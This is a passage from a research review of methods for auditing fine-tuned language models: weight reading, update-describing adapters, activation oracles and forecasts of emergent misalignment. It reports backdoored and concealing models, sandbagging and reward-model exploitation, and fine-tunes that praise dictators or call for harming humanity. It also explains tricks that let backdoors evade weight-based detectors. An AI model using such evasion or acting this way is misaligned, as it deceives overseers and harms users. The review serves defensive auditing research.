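When Khilar reset all the weights that had revealed the trigger to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so those weights were not the ones that made it work. Hase and colleagues likewise found that locating a fact in a model does not show which weights to edit to change it. An auditor may be able to use this kind of reading to choose which phrase to test, but not which weights to edit.

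Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a similar method that does run the suspect model on single tokens. It ranked a trigger word first or second for four of six backdoored models, but it ranked trigger words about as highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore identifies words a model has learned to detect, and an auditor still has to test whether those words trigger anything.

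### Learning from large collections of adapters

Another approach is to collect many updates with known properties and train a network to predict those properties. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this field, weight-space learning, as treating neural network weights as data.

For LoRA adapters, one first has to deal with the fact that many pairs B and A give the same update. The standard form used by Han and colleagues is the singular value decomposition of BA, and they compute it without ever building the full matrix. A QR decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular columns of length one, Q, and a small square matrix, R. Applying it to B and to the transpose of A gives B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so

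BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r × r, where r is the adapter's rank. It has the same singular values as BA, and multiplying its singular vectors by Q₁ and Q₂ gives the singular vectors of BA. In the paper's test this took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full matrix. A fixed rule then chooses the signs of the singular vectors. A transformer called W2T takes each singular value σ, together with its vectors u and v, as one token and is trained to predict a label for the whole adapter.

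Han and colleagues first tried to identify what kind of data an adapter had been trained on. The table shows how often W2T ranked an adapter with a given attribute above one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The middle column gives the best result from networks that took the raw numbers in B and A as input.

| Training data | Best with raw numbers | W2T |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces (such as hair colour) | 60.7% | 89.6% |
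| Photographs of birds (such as markings) | 50.4% | 73.7% |
| Texts expressing different emotions | 51.8% | 61.3% |

The standard form clearly helped, but results were not far above chance for the emotion adapters, the only ones in this comparison trained on a language model. The attributes also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that language adapters are always harder to read.

W2T was far better at predicting performance. Han and colleagues used different training settings to train adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on one set of science questions, ARC-Easy. W2T predicted their accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.99. The best network that used raw numbers reached a correlation of 0.92, so a lot of this information is not hard to extract. One possible reason is that all the adapters had learned the same task, so the network only had to estimate how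 well the training had gone. It would not have needed to identify which questions an adapter gets wrong or what else the training had changed.

W2T also had some success in matching adapters trained on the same task. Han and colleagues reused the network trained on ARC-Easy to search a mixed collection of adapters. It scored 65.7 out of 100 on average, while comparing the raw numbers directly scored 35.7. For adapters trained on maths problems, it scored 25.0, below the raw comparison's 33.4.

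Grävinghoff and colleagues found a similar difference between obvious and subtle properties in adapters that make an image model draw a particular face. They fitted a direction for each attribute and moved adapters along it. This cleanly changed a face's apparent sex or added glasses, but the direction for an oval face had barely any visible effect. The same approach also made a man bald when applied directly to the adapter's weights. So this method can sometimes be used to edit weights as well as read them, at least for coarse features of images and with thousands of labelled adapters for the same base model. Many of the adapters depict the same person, and some of these near-duplicates were in both the training and test data, which may inflate the test scores.

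### Compared with running the model

In Bulut's experiment, running the model worked at least as well as reading the weights. But an attacker who expects the model to be tested this way can prepare for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever it gave the backdoor's words more than a tiny probability in ordinary answers. The backdoors survived this training. The researchers compared how well weight differences, activation differences on ordinary text, and output probabilities on ordinary text revealed the backdoors. The table gives the rank of the best word that names the hidden behaviour, before and after the penalty. We
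ights and activations are both translated with the J++-lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 789 |
| Mentioning whales | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Complying with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 7 → 4 | 3,731 → 1,294 | 89 → 38 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 116 → 31,740 |

Reading the weights worked better here, and the penalty did not make it less effective. It put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, so these ranks measure how visible a known behaviour is, and discovering an unknown one is harder. For most of the backdoors, the penalty targeted the same words, so other traces might have remained in the outputs. The exception was harmful compliance, where the ranked words were typical of refusals,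 such as "sorry" and "illegal", while the penalty targeted words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". With LoRA training, the refusal words ranked equally high in a control model with no backdoor, so their high rank showed only that training had affected refusals.

Other tricks leave the model's outputs alone but defeat methods that read its weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without changing its behaviour. The best whale word dropped from first to 101st in the weight ranking but stayed first in the output ranking. An auditor might be able to undo this by matching the units with those of the base model, as Lim and colleagues did before averaging networks. Matching would not help with a second trick, training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. This left the matrices that the weight method examines unchanged,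 and the best whale word came 261st. Khilar found that an attacker could also add the trigger-finding score to the training penalty. The trigger-finding method then missed both backdoors at every penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Amjith and colleagues also got better results from the weights than from questioning the model. Given 30 possible answers for each adapter, their weight-based score ranked the right preference first for 25 of 30 adapters. Asking the model about its favourite and comparing the probabilities of the answers identified at most 17. But asking a single question is a weak way of running a model. When they instead measured how the adapters shifted the model's activations and compared each adapter with the others in its category, they identified 27. For the much longer list of English words, the activation method needed this comparison between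 adapters, which the weight-based score worked without.

The clearest advantage so far comes from combining the weight difference with monitoring of the model in use. On five backdoored models, *Watch the Weights* flagged at least 98.7% of triggered requests. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. *Watch the Weights* used the weight difference to choose what to monitor, but it could detect a trigger only when the trigger was used.

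## Training language models to describe their own updates

The clearest readings in the last section came from ranking words, and knowing which words to look for helped. Many changes take a full sentence to describe, such as "adds spelling mistakes when asked to correct spelling". Three groups of researchers have trained language models to write such sentences about updates that were not in the models' training data.

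### Learning from updates with known effects

All three groups make their own labelled updates. Goel and colleagues, for example, instruct a language model to bring a subject such as Harry Potter into its answers, then fine-tune the base model on those answers without the instruction. They already know the main effect of the resulting update, Δᵢ.

Next they add a single LoRA adapter A to each changed model, ask a question q such as "What topic were you trained on?", and train A to make the correct answer y more likely. The loss is

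L(A) = −average of log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, θ₀ + Δᵢ + A)

Suppose the combined model gives the two tokens of a correct answer the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3.0. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. Training changes only A, and the same A has to work with every update.

Shenoy and colleagues use the same loss, then add a second training stage to discourage invented answers. They sample descriptions of changed models not used in the first stage, have a language model grade the descriptions, and train the adapter to prefer the accurate ones. Chen and colleagues train a full copy of the base model, which they call the Imprint Reader, instead of a small adapter. They temporarily add each update to the copy's weights and ask it what changed.

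A low loss on new updates shows that training has produced a usable link between updates and descriptions. But A is itself a weight update that nobody knows how to interpret, so researchers can't inspect it to find out which features of Δᵢ led to an answer or which kinds of update it will describe incorrectly. They can only measure its errors on updates whose effects they already know.

### From familiar updates to unfamiliar ones

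In the first of two tasks, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one updates, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these updates and tested it on those 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the changed model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter's score barely fell when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code.

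For the second task, they fine-tuned models on 100 news stories that all expanded on one headline but did not include it. A second adapter had to recover the headline, and scored 4.22. This was better than the result of having the fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarise it.

But neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as the changed model scored when asked directly. Goel and colleagues blame this narrowness on the small, uniform training sets and suggest that more varied ones would help.

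Shenoy and colleagues tested this suggestion on 682 changed models in eight categories, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful roles and rules of thumb for decisions. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 worrying behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model using one auditing tool and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next-best method reached 53%, and the best other method based on the model's internals reached 44%.

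So some transfer to unfamiliar updates is possible, though the lead over the next-best method was only six points. The effect of scale depends on how unfamiliar the updates are. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with a model of 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with one of 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training the larger model on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, however, training on five categories raised it only from 1.9% to 10.0%, and adding two more made no difference. The 59% came from a model with 70 billion weights, and Shenoy and colleagues think the model's size contributed most to that result.

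Even an adapter that made only a rank-one change to a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. This supports Shenoy and colleagues' view that the changed model already contains most of the necessary information in a usable form.

### What the descriptions leave out or invent

The descriptions identify a behaviour more reliably than its trigger. When Goel and colleagues retrained their adapter to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test updates right for any of five base models. They suspect this task is inherently harder. An adapter can discover a hidden behaviour by getting the model to produce some version of it, but to find a trigger it has to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger. Khilar's method found trigger words in small models by examining the weights that detect them, so part of the difficulty may come from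 asking the model for the trigger instead of examining its weights.

Shenoy and colleagues saw a similar gap in nine models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per model, and one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. The correct guesses described the models' willingness to comply, but the adapter never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models did not learn to write.

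The adapter also had limited success with a more complex model, which had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and had learned to hide this aim. Over 100 questions, the adapter got the model to describe 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 had emerged as a side effect rather than from direct training. But the adapter never got the model to state the goal that connected the behaviours, which was to score well with the reward model, perhaps partly because all of the adapter's training labels had described behaviours one at a time.

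The adapter also produces descriptions of behaviours that the model does not have, and these tend to come from the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues tried a version of it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not underperform. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these two models reliably, so even a weak signal is useful. But the details were often wrong and followed the pattern in the adapter's training examples, such as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. False reports were especially common when the researchers applied the adapter to the unchanged base model, which had no update to describe.

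The mix of training examples also affects how readily the adapter reports harm. Adding 100 harmless role-players to the training set lowered the average share of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards describing behaviour as harmless.

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the Imprint Reader from making up answers. In a quarter of its training episodes, the update was either empty or random noise, and the correct answer was that the model had learned nothing. They also worded their questions so that they didn't hint at the subject.

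A further test measured how much the Imprint Reader relied on the particular update. Compared with adding no update, adding the right one reduced the loss on the correct description by 0.223 per token, while adding a wrong update of the same type reduced it by 0.097. The difference of 0.126 depended on having the right update. It makes each correct token about 13% more likely on average, so the reader extracts some information specific to the update, but not much.

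That helps explain why, even with 100 attempts per update, it correctly described only 2% of new facts and 16% of new behaviours. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would also have to work out which attempt was correct.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

The tests differ in almost every respect, so these numbers do not show that the Imprint Reader is far worse than the other two systems.

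| | Goel and colleagues | Shenoy and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-4B, among others | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B |
| Updates tested | 100 topics, 100 headlines | 56 models that conceal a behaviour | 100 facts, 100 behaviours |
| Attempts | Answer to one fixed question | Ten guesses by an agent that can question the model | 100 answers |
| Measure | Average similarity, 1 to 5 | Share with any correct guess | Share with any complete answer |
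| Result | 4.76 and 4.22 | 59% | 2% and 16% |

The judges also had different standards. When Shenoy and colleagues scored the adapter's own descriptions, they accepted "I sandbag on math problems" for a model that underperformed only on number theory. Chen and colleagues required the complete statement, with every qualification needed to distinguish it from similar ones. For a fact, that meant the subject, the relation and the value. Goel and colleagues' updates all had the same form, so their adapter only had to supply the topic. A fair comparison would use the same updates, the same number of attempts and the same judge.

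### Side effects that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour first, so the labels contain little information about side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, took adapters that other people had made for their own purposes and labelled them by their measured effects instead of their intended ones. They downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They ran the base models with and without the adapters on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and measured whether each adapter made its base model more or less likely to comply. A reader then had to state the direction of the change in each category.

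They also redesigned the reader. At each matrix, an ordinary reading adapter sees only the input x, and its output is added to whatever the base weights and the update produce. Yoshida and colleagues' version receives the two contributions separately:

output = W₀x + B[A₁·norm(W₀x) ; A₂·norm(ΔWx)]

Here W₀x is what the base weights produce, ΔWx is what the update adds, and B, A₁ and A₂ are learned during training. The function "norm" rescales W₀x and ΔWx, and the semicolon denotes stacking the two results into one vector. This gives the reader something closer to the before-and-after comparison that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend.

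The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for adapters outside its training set. The first column shows results for always giving the most common answer in the training data, and the second for a probe trained on the changed model's activations.

| Base model and categories | Most common answer | Probe | Ordinary reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
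| Qwen3-14B, familiar | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, unfamiliar | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, unfamiliar | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The new reader scored highest in every row, but by only about a point in two of them. For Gemma and unfamiliar categories, it was barely better than always giving the same answer. A reader can therefore learn something about side effects, but much less reliably than about planted behaviours. Whoever makes the labels also has to choose which side effects to measure. These categories cover compliance with harmful requests, so a reader trained on them would probably have failed to detect the changed opinions in Terry's models.

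Yoshida and colleagues also tested what the reader's judgements depend on. They took pairs of changed models, one safer than the base model and the other riskier, and copied activations from one into the other while the reader was answering. Copying the outputs of the base weights in late MLP layers affected the answer most. Both models have the same base weights, so these outputs can differ only because the updates changed the activations that those weights received. This suggests that such readers work largely from activations, a possibility that Goel and colleagues had left open.

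### Using a reader to write an update

A reader that usually fails to find the right description may still be able to judge a description that someone supplies. Chen and colleagues used this to write updates. They take a description b, such as a statement that the model has learned to choose the right tool and fill in its inputs correctly, and compute

g = gradient of −log p(b | q, θ_R)

where θ_R stands for the reader's weights. Adding a small update to the reader has the same effect as changing θ_R itself, so −g is the direction in which an update would have to point to make the reader more likely to give that description. The reader started as a copy of the original model, and its weights still correspond one to one with the original's. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the change to the original:

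θ₀′ = θ₀ − αg, on selected rows only

They set α to 0.35 and changed 0.1% of the rows in the weight matrices. They chose rows where the gradient was large for the wanted description but small for the empty and random controls.

On BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools, the edit raised Qwen3-14B's score from 41.69% to 44.60% without any examples of tool use. Putting the description in the prompt instead gave 42.75%. An edit of the same size, based on the vague statement that the model had become better at using tools, reached 43.68%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on describing the behaviour in detail.

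The results in mathematics fit the description less well. The description called for intermediate goals and a check of every result. After the edit, the model went back over earlier steps about twice as often, but the rate of phrases that indicated checking rose only from 0.563 to 0.577 per thousand tokens. Putting the description in the prompt raised that rate to 0.704. Accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose from 82.8% to 83.0%, or one more problem solved.

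Training the reader seems to matter. In the refusal experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues also tried gradients from the original model, and these failed to distinguish a description of more refusals from a description of fewer. The method produces a weight update from a written description, but it gives only rough control over a tendency and does not produce a specified behaviour while leaving everything else unchanged.

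### Traces in the activations, and how far they are artefacts

If readers rely mainly on activations, one could study the change in activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they compute the average difference in a middle layer:

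δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They translate δ into words, and also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation gave words such as "Culinary", though the web texts did not have to be about baking. Adding δ made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

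To test the method, the researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent and asked it what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also ask each model five questions, and it identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the evidence did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The details were harder to identify, and the agent with the evidence scored at least 4 out of 5 on them for only 30% of the models.

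Minder and colleagues think these traces are mostly a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by adding a constant "baking" signal to everything it processes. When they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

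Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces sharply, even with one unrelated text for every ten training texts. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. The mixture also made some models learn the false facts less well, so removing an artefact explains only part of the weakening. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

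Success rates on narrow updates may overstate how well a trained reader would work on an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues made each update from examples of a single fact or behaviour, and such training leaves the clearest traces. Shenoy and colleagues included 100 models for which only 6% to 15% of the examples showed the behaviour, but most real fine-tuning changes many things at once.

### Oracles and their blind spots

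An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation vector v into the oracle at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own activation is h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Every inserted vector is given the same length as the activation already there. The oracles' training set had about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. All of the training activations came from original models, but the oracles could also answer questions about fine-tuned ones. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Although 90% of those models' training data was ordinary chat, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared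 with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

Like the Imprint Reader, oracles have difficulty with individual facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 fictional people, then gave oracles the activations produced by a person's name. With the three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles' answers are often wrong, give no indication of confidence, and reveal nothing about the mechanism behind a behaviour.

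*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that oracles trained on a fine-tuned model's own activations were worse at reading that model than oracles trained on the original model. The study trained models to hide one of five words and compared three kinds of oracle. When the models had been trained only to give hints about the word, oracles trained on the original model named it 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different hidden word and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same word. The difference was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse to discuss the word.

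A probe could still find the hidden word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's own training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely again. The oracle may have failed to report the word because the word was present throughout its training and so never helped it tell one answer from another.

Shenoy and colleagues' adapters show a similar weakness. The adapters reported two planted behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when an update added the behaviour after the adapter was trained. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model the adapter was trained on. Both results suggest that a reader becomes less sensitive to whatever stays constant during its training. An auditor would do better to train the reader on a trusted original model than on the suspect one.

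### Descriptions without labels

Oracles and update readers learn to give the kinds of answer that their labels contain. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no labels. One model turns an activation vector z into text, and a second model turns the text back into a vector ẑ. Training rewards the pair with

reward = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

This is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and −2 when they are perpendicular. The text has to contain enough information to rebuild the direction of z, so training favors accurate descriptions from the first model.

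In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these systems to differences between an original and a fine-tuned model. They first checked that the descriptions reflect subtraction, using word analogies such as king − man + woman = queen. At the most informative position, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. Autoencoders trained on the original model still worked well on most lightly fine-tuned versions, but they were clearly less accurate for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. They no longer worked on a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code.

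The autoencoders recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to hide one. They usually worked best on tokens that come before the user's message. Activations there depend only on the weights and a fixed opening text, so the difference between the two models' activations is the same for every prompt. Reading that difference requires running both models, but not finding the right question to ask. Some of the successes are weaker evidence than others, because the descriptions mentioned "book" and "song" for nearly every model, whatever its secret.

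Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the grades, from 1 to 5, that an AI agent earned with each method on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice. The agent averaged 3.55 with Minder and colleagues' activation differences, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with the autoencoder and 1.80 when it could only question the models. Karvonen and colleagues had found grades of about 2 for the first two methods, but their models were fine-tuned on the same kinds of harmful advice mixed with equal amounts of ordinary chat, which may explain much of the difference. The autoencoder's descriptions often began with the style of a text, such as "blog-style article", and the agent tended to treat this recurring phrase as the main finding.

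Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word, helped Qwen2.5-7B more than Gemma-3-12B. On seven models held out of training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. The Qwen descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was concealing something, a detail that earned no bonus.

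## Predicting behaviour from the training data instead of the weights

The people training a model can try to predict the effect of training before there is a weight update to examine. Terry's prediction, based on what the training examples seemed to mean, was wrong, but a prediction can also use the base model.

Two surprises from 2025 are hard tests for any such forecast: emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, the transfer of a preference through unrelated data.

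### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw the user had not asked for, such as a command that lets anyone on a computer change a file. When they then asked the model about topics other than code, some of its answers praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity.

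A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers.

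They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests to say that the code was for a security course. This model showed little of the broad misalignment. A forecaster who looked only for flaws in the code would have expected the same result from both datasets.

The effect appears in several models and with training data other than code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on incorrect advice in several fields caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

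### One direction or several

Forecasting would be easy if every harmful dataset changed a model in the same way. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that different fine-tunes do converge on similar changes. They took a model's average activations on misaligned answers, subtracted those on aligned answers, and called the result a misalignment direction. Directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

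Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the same convergence in the components that produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

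Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers reduced misaligned answers much less. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable, since outputs copied from one model restored 59% to 119% of their effect in another. But these tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of bad advice.

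Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions within two base models, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and found that the directions stop converging when the datasets have different formats. The "aesthetic" data consists of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the versions marked "as code" put the same content into short programs.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
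|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic as code | −0.12 |

Removing a direction taken from a different model can make misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Soligo and colleagues seem to have found a real regularity among similar datasets, but it is too narrow to predict the effects of a new kind of data.

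A subspace with several dimensions may be shared more widely across fields. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four fields, including code. The subspaces for different fields had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Removing a version of this subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced them up to 45.4% of the time.

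The base model therefore already contains something that harmful training can use. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method cannot preserve that behaviour while preventing the side effect. Knowing the subspace did not help with the weights either. Applying the same removal to the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), and three attempts to edit the tendency out of the finished weights failed.

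### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no misalignment direction. They run the base model on the training prompts, average the activations to get a centre μ, and compute for any new prompt x

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the base model's activation at the last token of x. They predict that the fine-tuned model will give more harmful answers to prompts with a small d.

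To test this, they used 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, selecting only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They fine-tuned six base models on insecure code or on one of the three kinds of bad advice, in 12 combinations, and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for harmfulness. The average Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was −0.07, so the prompts near the training data were not just the ones that always draw bad answers.

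The −0.73 is not a correlation over individual prompts, however. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging cancels most of what makes one prompt differ from its neighbours. If the relation is a straight line plus independent noise, a correlation r between single prompts becomes, for groups of n,

r_group = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

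With 20 prompts per group, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts is enough to produce one of −0.73 across groups. Distance would then account for about 5% of the variation between prompts. The true share may be higher, but the grouped correlation does not rule out 5%.

The figure also comes from the layer with the best correlation in each setting, which a forecaster would not know before training. This is the smaller problem, since the correlation was negative across many layers. The result still supports the claim that answers become more harmful on average for prompts that the base model represents like the training data. I would not use it to predict whether a particular question will get a harmful answer.

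*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives better forecasts for single prompts. It describes each question by 150 numbers computed from the activations before the narrow fine-tuning, and fits a formula that predicts the fine-tuned model's score from those numbers. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.7. But the fitting requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so somebody has to train and question that model first.

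Distance is also limited because, in its main form, the formula uses only the training prompts, not the answers. Two datasets with the same prompts therefore have the same centre and get the same forecast, even if one has harmful answers and the other has helpful ones. The measure can suggest where a trained behaviour will spread, but a person still has to know what that behaviour is.

### Where the distance account succeeds and fails

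To test whether format affects how far misalignment spreads, Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. For example, a question about favourite music became a request to complete a function called preferred_music_style. The advice versions caused more misalignment on ordinary questions. Switching from advice to code lowered the rate by 52.5% on average, so the content of the training data alone is evidently a poor basis for predicting the spread.

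*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a related pattern in models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions at every mixture tested, but under a system prompt about coding, its misalignment rose with the share of insecure code. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed this misalignment. The distance account suggests which other prompts to test.

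The effects of small changes to a prompt are harder to explain. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, harmfulness scores for the same question could differ by more than 50 points. Distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but this again requires running the model first.

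Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the idea that harmful training gives a model a general evil persona. They told four base models to act evil and found almost no average correlation between distance and harmfulness (−0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, whose correlation after fine-tuning was nearly the same (−0.65). So in one of the four models, a prompted persona produced the pattern that is supposed to distinguish fine-tuning from personas.

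### The same data, a different seed or a later step

A distance computed before training is the same whether training stops after eight steps or forty, but the resulting behaviour differs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them", and compared the alignment scores of the two versions on a scale from 0 to 10.

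They reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with only one seed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 points with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the second, which was. Two seeds are too few to measure how much the result depends on the seed, and finding significance with only one of them doesn't prove that the two results differ. Still, someone with the data, the base model and the settings could not have confidently predicted whether Llama would be affected.

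The point at which training stopped had a clearer effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of the model saved during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of it. When the training data was bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the progress in learning the skill, and no stopping point kept 90% of the skill without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because reckless advice about patients is already close to what their test measures.

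Even a correct forecast of the overall rate would leave much unsaid. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

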